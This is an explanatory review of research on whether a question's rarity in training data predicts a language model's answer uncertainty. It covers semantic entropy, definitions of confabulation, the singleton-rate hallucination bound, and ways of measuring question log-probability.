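# Does the frequency of a question in training data predict a language model's uncertainty about its answer?

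## The hypothesis and the terms it depends on

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It learns to do this from its pretraining data, a very large body of text. Language models answer most questions fluently whether or not the answer is right, so researchers would like to know in advance which questions will lead a model to invent an answer. One natural hypothesis is that the rarer a question is in a model's training data, the more uncertain the model's answer will be.

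The question "What is the capital of France?" appears all over the web along with its answer, and a model asked it ten times will very likely answer Paris every time. "What is the function of the stard10 protein?" is a specialist's question. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, put it repeatedly to Meta's LLaMA 2 Chat 70B. The model gave different answers, including that the protein inhibits the mTOR pathway, organises the cell's skeleton, regulates meiosis, and regulates fat metabolism. The protein's actual function is to transport fats. The hypothesis predicts such varied answers to a rare question, but Farquhar and colleagues did not count how often the protein appears in LLaMA 2's training data, so the example only illustrates the hypothesis. A test needs one number for how common the question is and another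 for how uncertain the answer is, and people have defined each in several ways.

### Tokens and probabilities

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Given some text, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next in the training text.

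The probability of a longer stretch of text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.2 have a joint probability of 0.01. Such products soon become tiny, so researchers add the logarithms of the probabilities instead, which gives a log-probability of about −4.6 for those three tokens. Longer texts get lower totals because they have more tokens, so many studies divide the total by the number of tokens.

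Summing token log-probabilities over a question gives the question log-probability, one possible measure of how common the question is. Summing them over an answer, with the question as context, gives the log-probability of that answer. The definitions don't require the two to be related. For example, almost nobody has ever written a request to repeat the phrase "quince ladder 88 tundra", yet any competent model will copy the phrase with near certainty. So if models are more uncertain about their answers to rare questions, that is a result of how they learn and not of how the terms are defined.

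The software that runs a language model can pick each token at random in proportion to its probability, so a new random seed may give a new answer. Or it can always pick the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding and gives the same answer every time.

### Confabulation

"Making up answers" is too vague a phrase to measure, so Farquhar and colleagues narrowed it to *confabulation*, meaning fluent claims that are "both wrong and arbitrary". An answer is arbitrary if it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model is asked "What is the target of Sotorasib?", a question about a cancer drug. Under identical instructions, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. OATML, the Oxford research group behind the paper, explains in the blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic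 entropy* that the practical test is to ask the same question again with a different seed and see whether the answer changes.

Farquhar and colleagues deliberately leave out several other kinds of error. A model may be consistently wrong because its training data contained a common misconception, produce falsehoods because training rewarded them, or fail systematically at reasoning or at applying what it learned to new cases. They think it is unhelpful to group all these errors under the usual word "hallucination", because the mechanisms differ.

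The narrow definition of confabulation suits the hypothesis well. When a model repeats a popular misconception, the question has appeared many times in its training data and the model answers it consistently, as the hypothesis predicts, even though the answer is wrong. Such cases should not be counted as failures of the hypothesis or as confabulations.

Researchers do not agree on what "confabulation" means. Zhou, Medina and Chawla, in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, use it for any fluent but incorrect content. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, uses it for a confident wrong answer given when the model could have refused. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, reserve it for an answer that stays wrong, with no admission of uncertainty, under every rewording, instruction and decoding setting they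 try. If any of these changes produces the right answer, they call the error a *semantic illusion*. A wrong answer about Sotorasib is a semantic illusion under this definition, because another sample gives the right answer. This is nearly the opposite of the 2024 usage, even though Yarin Gal is an author of both papers.

The two senses of "confabulation" can overlap. A model that gives a different wrong function for a protein at every attempt confabulates under both definitions. From here on, "confabulation" means an answer that is both wrong and arbitrary, as Farquhar and colleagues defined it.

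"Hallucination" also lacks a consistent definition. Kim and colleagues reviewed 91 papers with the word in their titles, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error, 40% as any factual error, and most of the rest as unfaithfulness to a source document. Findings about "hallucination" in different papers may therefore concern quite different things.

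### Semantic entropy

If confabulated answers are arbitrary, we can measure the arbitrariness by asking the same question many times and seeing how much the answers differ. The standard measure of spread is entropy. To calculate it, we multiply the probability of each possible answer by the logarithm of that probability, add the results and flip the sign. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads over more answers. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

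Entropy computed over raw text treats "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, so it can overstate a model's uncertainty. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced semantic entropy, which groups answers with the same meaning before computing entropy. In the paper's illustration, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94 nats. Merging the two Paris answers lowers it to 0.33, which much better reflects that the model is fairly sure the capital of France is Paris.

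The procedure has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question from the same model, changing only the random seed. Farquhar and colleagues took ten.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other when read as an answer to that question. A second language model makes this judgement.
3. Add up the probability within each group and compute the entropy over the groups:

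$$SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $c$ runs over the groups of answers with the same meaning. Some companies do not reveal their models' probabilities, and for those cases Farquhar and colleagues offer a discrete version, in which $p(c \mid x)$ is simply the share of samples that fell into the group. They found that it performs about as well, and it is easy to do by hand. For ten samples:

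| How the ten answers group | Calculation | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| All ten agree | −1 × ln 1 | 0 |
| Groups of 5, 3 and 2 | −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) | about 1.03 nats |
| Ten different answers | −10 × (0.1 ln 0.1) | about 2.30 nats |

The maximum measurable value is 2.30, because ten samples cannot distinguish a model that spreads its answers over ten possibilities from one that spreads them over a thousand. This limits the test of the hypothesis for very rare questions, where it predicts the greatest spread. Small amounts of spread can also be missed. A model that gives its most common answer 90% of the time will produce ten identical answers in about 35% of trials, so a measured zero indicates little spread rather than none.

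The grouping step also makes mistakes. When asked when BSkyB launched its digital service, LLaMA 2 sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The software counted these as different meanings and scored the model as uncertain. OATML describes the reverse mistake, in which software treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer to a question about encephalitis that depended on the difference. When Kuhn and colleagues checked 300 generations by hand, the automatic judgements of whether answers meant the same thing were right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. That is accurate enough for averages over hundreds of questions, but less so for a single question.

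The formula for estimating semantic entropy from samples changed between 2023 and 2024, which matters when comparing numbers across papers. The 2023 version averaged the groups' log-probabilities with equal weight. The 2024 version weights each group by its probability, and OATML reports much better results with it.

### Uncertainty, error and calibration

A model's uncertainty about a question depends on all the answers it might give and how likely it is to give each one, while an error is a single answer that is factually wrong. Uncertainty and error often occur together, but either can occur without the other. For example, a model that splits evenly between two answers, one of them correct, is uncertain but will be right half the time.

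When Kazei asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, it confidently named someone other than Rod Steiger, the correct answer. Over all 784 of Kazei's questions, the tokens of correct answers had a typical probability of about 0.90 and those of incorrect answers about 0.86, with so much overlap that the figure is of little use for telling them apart. Kazei used greedy decoding throughout and never sampled a second answer, so we don't know whether the model would have named a different actor on another try. An average over tokens also depends heavily on phrasing, because a model can assign a high probability to "The award went to" and a much lower one to the name that follows.

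Error detection is usually measured by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking. Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy and 0.691 for entropy over raw text across 30 combinations of model and question set. Semantic entropy falls short of 1 partly because it was never meant to catch errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions. These results are decent evidence that semantic entropy helps detect errors, but they come from LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral models that newer ones have long since replaced, so the exact figure shouldn't be assumed to hold for current systems.

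A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of a single answer. A calibrated model's confidence can still be no help in distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. For example, a model that gives every answer 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5.

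"Confidence" can mean either the probability a model gives to its answer or the number it writes when asked how sure it is. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the model's average self-rating with semantic entropy, using five sampled answers per question. The two measures may not agree, so asking models to rate themselves does not by itself measure their answer uncertainty.

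Since 2024, research has mainly added a better account of when high entropy does not indicate ignorance. Some questions have several right answers. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) use the example "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", to which heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. They estimate how often each answer occurs with the question in a body of text and find roughly equal shares, which give an entropy of 1.1 nats. That is slightly higher than the entropy of the 5–3–2 split in the table above, but a model that exactly reproduced the shares for the fire triangle would have nothing left to learn about the question.

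Tomov and colleagues write the total uncertainty as a sum of two parts:

$$CE(p^*, p) = H(p^*) + KL(p^* \,\|\, p)$$

Here $p^*$ is the true distribution over right answers and $p$ is the model's distribution. $H(p^*)$ measures how spread out the right answers are, which depends only on the question. The $KL$ term measures the model's ignorance, meaning how far $p$ is from $p^*$. If there is only one right answer, $H(p^*)$ is zero and high entropy in the model's answers guarantees high ignorance. If there are several, high entropy no longer guarantees this, and nobody can determine the model's ignorance from its answers alone. Existing methods did little better than chance on such questions.

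Ilia and Aziz (2024), in *Variability Need Not Imply Error*, had made the point informally with the question "What is a date?", where "date" can mean a fruit, a day or an evening out. They also describe the opposite case, a hypothetical model that gives the same nonsensical answer nearly every time and therefore scores as certain.

The number of good answers a question has can skew a study of the hypothesis in the wrong direction. "Name a princess in *Frozen*" has two good answers, while "Which princess in *Frozen* can make ice with her hands?" has only one. The second question is longer and presumably rarer, but a model's answers to it should vary less, for reasons unrelated to what the model has learned.

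Refusals can also distort measured entropy. Ten replies of "I don't know" all mean the same thing, so they form one group and score an entropy of zero. In Kazei's data, refusals also had high token probabilities. If a model has learned to decline unfamiliar questions, its measured entropy will fall on the questions where the hypothesis predicts a rise, so refusals must be counted separately. How often models refuse depends on the incentives in training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) attributes much of their guessing to benchmarks that give no credit for admitting uncertainty.

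### Three versions of "common"

"A rare question" can mean three things, so the hypothesis has three versions. In the common-wording version, the predictor of uncertainty is how often the text of the question, or text much like it, occurs in the training data. In the common-subject version, it is how much the data contains about the person, place or thing the question is about. In the often-stated-fact version, it is how many times the particular fact appears, in any wording.

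One of the examples in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* is a question about the title of the dissertation of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist. Three models gave three different wrong titles. Is it a rare question? The pattern "What was the title of so-and-so's dissertation?" is perfectly ordinary, and most of what makes the sentence improbable is the name. Kalai himself is fairly well known in his field. The title of his dissertation probably appears in rather few places. So the question is rare as a fact, middling as a subject and unremarkable as wording. (Three models that disagree are also not the same as one uncertain model. Each might give its own wrong title every time.)

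A question can also use unusual wording to ask about a well-known fact, as in "Which municipality houses the seat of government of the French Republic?" The model should be less certain of its answer here than for "What is the capital of France?" if its uncertainty depends on how common the wording is, but highly certain of Paris if it depends on how common the fact is.

The version of the hypothesis about how often a fact is stated has the most direct mechanism. Each time a fact occurs in the training data, training slightly raises the probability of the right answer in similar contexts. A subject's fame has a less direct effect, because more text about the subject gives each fact more chances to appear but doesn't guarantee that it will appear often. Many facts about Einstein, for example, are found only in specialist archives. The wording of a question matters in its own right only if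 unfamiliar phrasing interferes with the model's use of what it has learned. That is possible, but it is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

Much of the published evidence is about topics rather than individual questions, and about errors rather than uncertainty. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) had 38 models produce a total of more than 8,900 scholarly references and checked them automatically. Recall quality rose along an S-shaped curve with a combination of model size and how well the training data covers the topic. This is a strong result about topics, but a model that invents a new false reference each time gets the same accuracy score as one that always repeats the same false reference, and only the first is confabulating.

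In ordinary data the three kinds of commonness rise and fall together, since people ask more questions about famous subjects and write down more facts about them. Researchers therefore use two statistics. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together, and the hypothesis predicts a negative correlation between the commonness of a question and the semantic entropy of its answers. A partial correlation measures what remains after removing the influence of other quantities. If question log-probability correlates with entropy, but the correlation vanishes after controlling for the subject's fame and the question's length, then those two quantities explain the correlation. This correction works only for measured quantities and, in its usual form, only for straight-line relations. Counts of how often a fact appears are hard to get right, so a small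 partial correlation for wording may only reflect the part of the fact's frequency that the count missed.

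## What theory predicts about rare questions

A model can't learn a fact that is missing from its training data, and a fact is more likely to be missing if fewer people have written it down. This is the main theoretical reason to expect a question's frequency to predict the model's uncertainty about its answer, but the prediction requires several other assumptions, some of which are doubtful.

### Facts that no rule predicts

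Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, distinguish facts that follow from a rule from *arbitrary* facts, which don't. A model that has learned how numbers are ordered can work out that 572 is less than 120,523 even if nobody ever wrote that down. Their example of an arbitrary fact is that Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. If such a fact is missing from the training data, no learning algorithm can recover it.

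In 1953, I. J. Good published a method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating the chance that the next mention added to a text will state a fact the text lacks. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 mentions of people's birthdays, and 200 of these are the only mention of that person's birthday. If you remove one mention at random, there is a 20% chance that the other 999 don't contain that birthday. The chance that mention number 1,001 is new should be about the same. The estimate is therefore the share of mentions that are singletons, meaning facts that appear exactly once.

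Pretraining on those mentions teaches a model to imitate the text, so about 20% of the birthdays it states should belong to people whose birthdays it never saw. It has no information about those dates, and 364 of the 365 possible dates for each person are wrong, so nearly all of that 20% will be false. Kalai and Vempala prove a version of this for a model that generates text without being asked a question. They assume that nothing in the training data indicates which unseen statements are more likely to be true. This assumption fails for statements about the lunches of people who eat the same thing every day, and a model that learned their habits might make fewer errors.

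### The bound for questions and answers

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the result to questions and allows "I don't know" as a response. In its arbitrary-facts model, each question has one correct answer, and every possible answer is equally likely to be the correct one, whatever the answers to other questions. The training data consists of $N$ examples, each a question with a response. The response is either the correct answer or "I don't know", and never an error. The singleton rate $sr$ is the number of questions that the data answers exactly once, divided by $N$. Then, with a probability of at least 99%:

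$$\text{err} \;\ge\; sr \;-\; \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} \;-\; \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} \;-\; \delta$$

- $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's responses that are wrong, if people ask each question as often as it occurs in the training distribution.
- $|E_c|$ is the number of wrong answers available for question $c$, and the formula uses the smallest such number. For birthdays it is 364, which makes the term about 0.005. For yes-or-no questions it is 1, which makes the term 2 and the bound useless.
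- The third term allows for luck in which examples ended up in the data. It shrinks as $N$ grows.
- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. Take every answer to which the model gives a probability above $1/\min_c|E_c|$. Then $\delta$ is the gap between the total probability that the model gives these answers and the total that they have in the training distribution.

Suppose 20% of the examples are birthdays that appear exactly once. With a billion examples, a perfectly calibrated model must be wrong at least 18.9% of the time. With only a million, the third term grows to 0.118 and the minimum falls to 7.7%. The theorem also shows that some calibrated learner would be wrong at most about 20% of the time in the billion-example case, so the lower bound couldn't be raised by much.

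Pretraining tends to keep $\delta$ small. If a model gave its favoured answers too much probability in total, scaling them all down would improve its predictions, and training pushes the model towards such improvements. A model that replied "I don't know" to everything would make no errors, but it would be badly calibrated, because the training data usually does contain an answer. The bound therefore constrains only base models, which have had only pretraining. Developers train chatbots further, partly to make them say when they don't know, and the theorem sets no minimum error rate for the resulting models.

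The number of singletons matters because it indicates how many other facts are missing from the training data. The bound does not mean that models get the singletons themselves wrong, since those are in the training data and a good enough learner would memorise them.

The bound also doesn't explain every invented answer. Kalai and Vempala note that scholarly references should have a low singleton rate, because authors list their papers on web pages and CVs and other people cite them. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Something other than missing data must be responsible, and limited model capacity is one possible cause.

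Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum, Santosh Vempala and Edwin Zhang, who also wrote the 2025 paper, published *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* in *Nature* in April 2026. They keep the bound unchanged, including its constants, and report that an empirical study, *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), largely corroborates it. They shift the emphasis to how benchmarks reward guessing and add a new experiment.

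The experiment also bears on confabulation. Each of four models answered 4,326 short factual questions twice, compared its two answers to each question, and declined to reply if they disagreed. The published scores imply that this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, while its right answers fell only from 49% to 42%. For Claude Opus 4.5, wrong answers fell from 30% to 20%. So most of GPT-5's errors changed on a second attempt, as confabulations do, but many didn't. Kalai and colleagues did not record how rare the questions were, so the results are evidence about the kind of error but not its cause.

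### What a calibrated learner does with a single question

The bound limits an average over many questions and does not give the entropy of the answers to any one question. That entropy depends on how the particular learner behaves. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) describes a learner that is perfectly calibrated within the arbitrary-facts model.

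If the training data answered a question, this learner gives the memorised answer. If not, it picks uniformly at random from all the possible answers. In both cases it also says "I don't know" as often as the training distribution does, but we ignore those responses here. The entropy of its answers is then zero for a birthday it has seen and ln 365, or 5.90 nats, for one it hasn't. Ten samples for an unseen birthday would all be different dates about 88% of the time, giving an estimated entropy of ln 10, or 2.30 nats, which is the maximum for ten samples.

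Entropy in this model doesn't fall gradually as a fact becomes more common. A birthday mentioned once and a birthday mentioned a thousand times both score zero. A gradual relation appears only in averages, because a rarer fact is less likely to have made it into the data at all. If we expect a fact to be mentioned $\lambda$ times in a training set of a given size, the chance that it is missing is about $e^{-\lambda}$:

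| Expected mentions of the birthday | Chance that it is missing | Average entropy of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 5.34 nats |
| 1 | 37% | 2.17 nats |
| 3 | 5% | 0.29 nats |
| 10 | 0.005% | under 0.001 nats |

A study of thousands of birthdays would find a strong correlation between a person's fame and the model's uncertainty, even though the model either knows a given birthday or doesn't. Nearly all of the effect would lie below about five expected mentions, because an ideal learner gains nothing from further repetition.

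Unlike ideal learners, real networks forget some of their training data. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model of finite size must compress its data and will therefore lose some arbitrary facts, such as specific dates. The proof does not identify which facts are lost, but they are probably the rarest ones. The training objective weights the error on each question by how often the question occurs, so losing the rarest facts adds the least to the total error. Forgetting of this kind would turn the sharp step between zero mentions and one into a gradual slope, which is closer to what the hypothesis claims. This argument is plausible, but it is not part of the singleton theorem.

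A second learner could assign one arbitrary date to each person whose birthday it never saw, and repeat that date every time. It would be wrong exactly as often as the learner that picks at random, but its entropy would be zero. It is miscalibrated because it is confident in answers that are nearly always wrong. Even $\delta = 0$ wouldn't completely rule out such a learner, because $\delta$ compares only totals, so underconfidence about seen birthdays can offset overconfidence about unseen ones.

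### Why probability theory requires no link

The case against the hypothesis starts from an identity:

$$p(\text{question}, \text{answer}) = p(\text{question}) \times p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})$$

The question log-probability is the logarithm of the first factor, the probability of the question. Answer entropy depends only on the second, the probability of each answer given the question. Any value of the first can be combined with any distribution in the second, and the product is still a valid probability distribution. Suppose a question has a probability of $10^{-40}$. The model might give each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365, or it might give one date a probability of 1. Both would still be possible if the question had a probability of $10^{-10}$.

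Any link must therefore come from training, as it does in the arbitrary-facts model, where rare questions are the ones whose answers are likely to be missing. All four combinations are possible:

| | Answer likely to be certain | Answer likely to be uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Common question** | What is the chemical symbol for gold? | What should I cook for dinner tonight? |
| **Rare question** | Is 572 less than 120,523? | What is Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday? |

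Only the last of these placements comes with data. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports that DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to reply only if it knew the date. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

The dinner question is a weak counterexample because it has many good answers. It is harder to find a common question that has one well-established answer and still leaves a good model uncertain, because text that contains the question often contains the answer too. This supports the hypothesis. But rare questions that a model answers with certainty are easy to find, and they count against it. Anyone can produce endless sums and comparisons that nobody has ever written down and that a competent model will get right every time. The hypothesis therefore holds, at best, for arbitrary facts.

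A model can also be uncertain when the question contains everything needed to answer it. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* attributes the error mainly to a poor model for the task, since DeepSeek-V3 processes text as tokens rather than individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out in its reasoning, counts correctly.

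### Confident errors from frequent answers

The arbitrary-facts model makes every possible answer equally likely, so its calibrated learner spreads its answers widely when a fact is missing. In most real questions, some answers are more likely than others. A language model with no information about an obscure French chemist can still guess that the chemist was born in Paris. If 60% of French chemists were born there, a calibrated model would give Paris a probability of 0.6 and be right 60% of the time when it answers Paris. But if a model gives the frequent answer far more probability than is justified, its answers will hardly vary even when they are wrong.

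Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a formal account of how this could happen. They treat answering as a two-stage inference. The model picks out a cue in the prompt, which they call a key, and then retrieves a pattern associated with it, which they call a task. Each key-task pair has a prior probability equal to its relative frequency in the pretraining data.

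In their example, someone asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The phrase "50 metres" goes with walking in a great deal of text, so many models recommend walking, although the car has to be there. Walking is the "shortcut" answer, frequent but wrong. Write $f_s$ for the prior probability of the pairing behind the shortcut answer, and $q_s$ for the chance that this pairing, once the model has settled on it, produces that answer. Let $f_r$ and $q_r$ be the same quantities for the right answer. In this notation, their main theorem is:

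$$\frac{P(\text{shortcut answer})}{P(\text{right answer})} \;\gtrsim\; \frac{f_s}{f_r} \times \frac{q_s}{q_r}$$

The first ratio on the right is how much more frequent the shortcut pairing is. The second compares how reliably each pairing leads to its own answer, and Hu and colleagues assume that it is at least 1. If each pairing always leads to its answer and the shortcut is nine times as frequent, the wrong answer gets a probability of 0.9 and the entropy is 0.33 nats. If the shortcut is 99 times as frequent, the entropy drops to 0.06 nats. The model therefore becomes more certain of the wrong answer as the correct association gets rarer relative to the shortcut, which is the opposite of what the singleton argument would lead us to expect.

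The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the prompt does not shift the balance between the two candidate keys. If the model ignores the evidence in the prompt, it isn't surprising that frequency determines the result. A more realistic extension in the appendix lets the prompt multiply or divide the weight of each pairing by up to a factor $B$. The shortcut is then guaranteed to outweigh the alternative only if it is more than $B^2$ times as frequent, which is 100 times for $B = 10$.

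The formula extends to missing facts, since a correct pairing with a count near zero cannot compete with the shortcut. But Hu and colleagues explicitly exclude from their experiments answers that a model invents when it lacks the knowledge. They wrote 2,925 questions that ask a model to choose between two similar scientists, with one decisive detail that rules out the wrong one. Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a low reasoning setting chose wrongly 24% of the time. In 61% of those errors, it answered correctly when asked about the decisive detail separately for each scientist, so the errors were mostly failures to use a fact.

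Hu and colleagues could not measure how often any association occurs in the models' training data, so they scored each scientist's fame from Wikipedia instead. All eight combinations of model and setting erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, the opposite of what a simple preference for famous names would produce. For GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting, the error rate was 8.2% in those cases and 13.5% in the others. They conclude that the shortcut must be a specific association, such as one between a scientist and an award, but that remains a guess until someone counts such associations in the training data.

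Evidence that models make these errors confidently is mixed. Semantic entropy from Llama 3.1 8B separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.53, so its answers varied about as much when it was right as when it was wrong. That fits confident errors, but it would also fit a model whose answers vary on every question. Self-ratings are slightly more informative. DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning rated its confidence at 85 out of 100 on average whether it was right or wrong, while GPT-5.2 at the high setting averaged 91 when right and 81 when wrong.

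### Predictions for wording, subject and fact

The arbitrary-facts model has exactly one question for each fact and one way to state each answer, so it can't separate the wording of a question from the frequency of the fact. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* treats unusual prompts, such as "What's heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?", as a separate cause of error but offers no theorem about them. The predictions below for the common-wording version of the hypothesis therefore extend the theories and do not come from their proofs. The column for no link uses the factorisation argument as a null hypothesis, because the identity itself permits any pattern.

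| What is common | If uncertainty comes from missing facts | If there is no link | If models fall back on frequent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wording | No effect of its own. Any correlation with entropy should vanish after controlling for how often the data states the fact. | No correlation, apart from side effects such as how many good answers a question has. | Familiar wording can lower entropy by triggering a frequent association, even a wrong one. |
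| The subject | Lower entropy on average, because more of a famous subject's facts are in the data. The effect should vanish after the same control. | No correlation. | Fame can produce consistent errors, if a little-known fact about the subject competes with a famous one. |
| The fact | A steep fall in entropy over the first few mentions and little change afterwards. | No correlation. | Entropy depends on how the fact's count compares with that of its strongest rival. It is highest when the two are close. |

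The accounts differ most when the training data rarely states a fact and a wrong alternative is popular. If uncertainty comes from missing facts, the model should give a different answer each time. If the model instead falls back on frequent answers, it should give the popular wrong one nearly every time, and semantic entropy would be close to zero.

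## How the commonness of a question is measured

Researchers measure how common a question is by computing its probability under a model, counting pieces of its text in the training data, or estimating how well known its subject or answer is. The choice of measure determines which version of the hypothesis a study tests. It also affects the result, because a noisy measure usually makes a real correlation look smaller.

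### Question log-probability

The question log-probability can be a sum over tokens or a mean per token:

$$LP(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{m} \ln p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \qquad\qquad MeanLP(x) = \frac{LP(x)}{m}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $m$ is its number of tokens, and $x_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before token $t$. Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, average from the second token onwards, because the model has nothing from which to predict the first one. The computation takes one forward pass, meaning one run of the model over the text:

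1. Split the question into tokens.
2. Run the model over the whole question without generating anything. At each position, it outputs a score for every token that could come next.
3. Convert the scores to log-probabilities, and at each position keep the one for the token that does come next.
4. Add these up and, for the mean, divide by their number.

This is far cheaper than measuring semantic entropy.

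The sum and the mean can rank two questions in opposite orders. For example, a terse question about an obscure protein might have 6 tokens and a total of −30 nats, while a wordy question about the capital of France might have 20 tokens and a total of −60 nats. The protein question is more common by the sum, by a factor of $e^{30}$ (about ten trillion), but the question about France is more common by the mean, at −3 nats per token against −5.

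If "common" means how often we should expect to see this exact text, the sum is the right choice, because any particular long text is rare. But the sum largely measures length, and length can affect a model's answers for reasons unrelated to commonness, such as when a longer question narrows down what counts as a good answer. The mean removes most of the effect of length on the score. *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (2024) also uses a compromise, which divides the sum by $((5+m)/6)^{0.8}$. With this formula, the protein question scores −18.5 and the France question −19.2, nearly a tie. A result that depends on which of these formulas the researcher picked is weak evidence about whether commonness predicts uncertainty.

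### Names, context and post-training

A rare name lowers the log-probability of a question even if the wording is ordinary. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) illustrates this with two equally fluent sentences of the same length, one mentioning France and the other Tuvalu. If France is 1,000 times as common in the training data, and the model's predictions reflect that, replacing France with Tuvalu lowers the log-probability by ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats. In a seven-token question, that is about 1 nat per token.

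Linguists correct for this with a score called SLOR. It subtracts each token's unigram log-probability, which is the logarithm of how often the token occurs regardless of context:

$$SLOR(x) = \frac{\ln p(x) - \sum_t \ln p_u(x_t)}{m}$$

The 6.9 nats now cancel. Linguists want this because they study how acceptable a sentence is and treat the rarity of its words as noise. For the hypothesis, however, the rarity of a name is evidence about the question's subject. SLOR is therefore better for testing the common-wording version of the hypothesis, because plain log-probability mixes wording with subject.

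The correction works less well when a name consists of several tokens. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the word "Manifesto" is split into "Man", "if" and "esto", and the frequency of those pieces is a poor guide to the frequency of the whole word. Splitting also distorts the mean. Suppose the rest of a question has 6 tokens totalling −18 nats, a mean of −3. Adding a name that is a single token with a log-probability of −10 lowers the mean to −4. But if the name has four tokens, with log-probabilities of −10, −0.5, −0.3 and −0.2, the mean is −2.9. The question looks slightly more common than it did without the name, because the last three tokens were easy to guess from the first. If the name is unfamiliar, the later tokens are hard to guess too, and the mean falls.

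Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, model the probability of a sentence as depending on how likely anyone is to express its message and on whether the sentence is grammatical. Under GPT-2, a small model from 2019, "The moons emerge" is less probable than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. A question can likewise have a low log-probability because its subject is rare, its phrasing is odd or it contains a typing error. To separate these influences, they compare sentences that share a message. Two wordings of one question ask for the same fact, so the difference between their log-probabilities comes almost entirely from the wording.

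Text placed before the question also affects the measurement. Researchers often begin a prompt with a few solved examples, and chat software wraps each question in a template that marks who is speaking. An average over the whole prompt mostly reflects this extra text. With five examples of 20 tokens each before a 15-token question, only 13% of the tokens belong to the question. A better measure keeps the extra text as context but averages over the question's tokens alone. Zhang and colleagues isolated the question when they counted phrases in the training data, but they don't specify whether they also did so for log-probability.

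Even with that precaution, context can change which of two sentences is more probable under a model. *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (2022) reports that this sometimes happened when the same text preceded both sentences.

Post-training is a more basic problem. A base model's probabilities estimate the frequencies in its training text. Developers then train chatbots further on sample conversations and ratings of their answers. This changes the probabilities for reasons unrelated to how common any text is, so a chatbot's log-probability for a question no longer estimates text frequency. If the developer has released the base model, researchers can score the questions with it and study the chatbot's answers separately, but many developers don't release it.

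### Errors in the probabilities of rare text

Base models also misjudge rare text. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, built an artificial language whose probabilities they could compute exactly. They trained a version of GPT-2 on 1.5 million sentences from the web and treated the sentences it generated as the language. They trained new models on a million of those generated sentences and used these models to estimate the probabilities of 500,000 others.

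The new models underestimated the probability of these sentences, and the error was larger for rarer ones. Training on 30 million sentences reduced the error, but it levelled off above zero. The missing probability had gone to garbled text. When LeBrun and colleagues randomly swapped, deleted, inserted and replaced tokens up to 30 times per sentence, the model overestimated the probability of the altered sentences.

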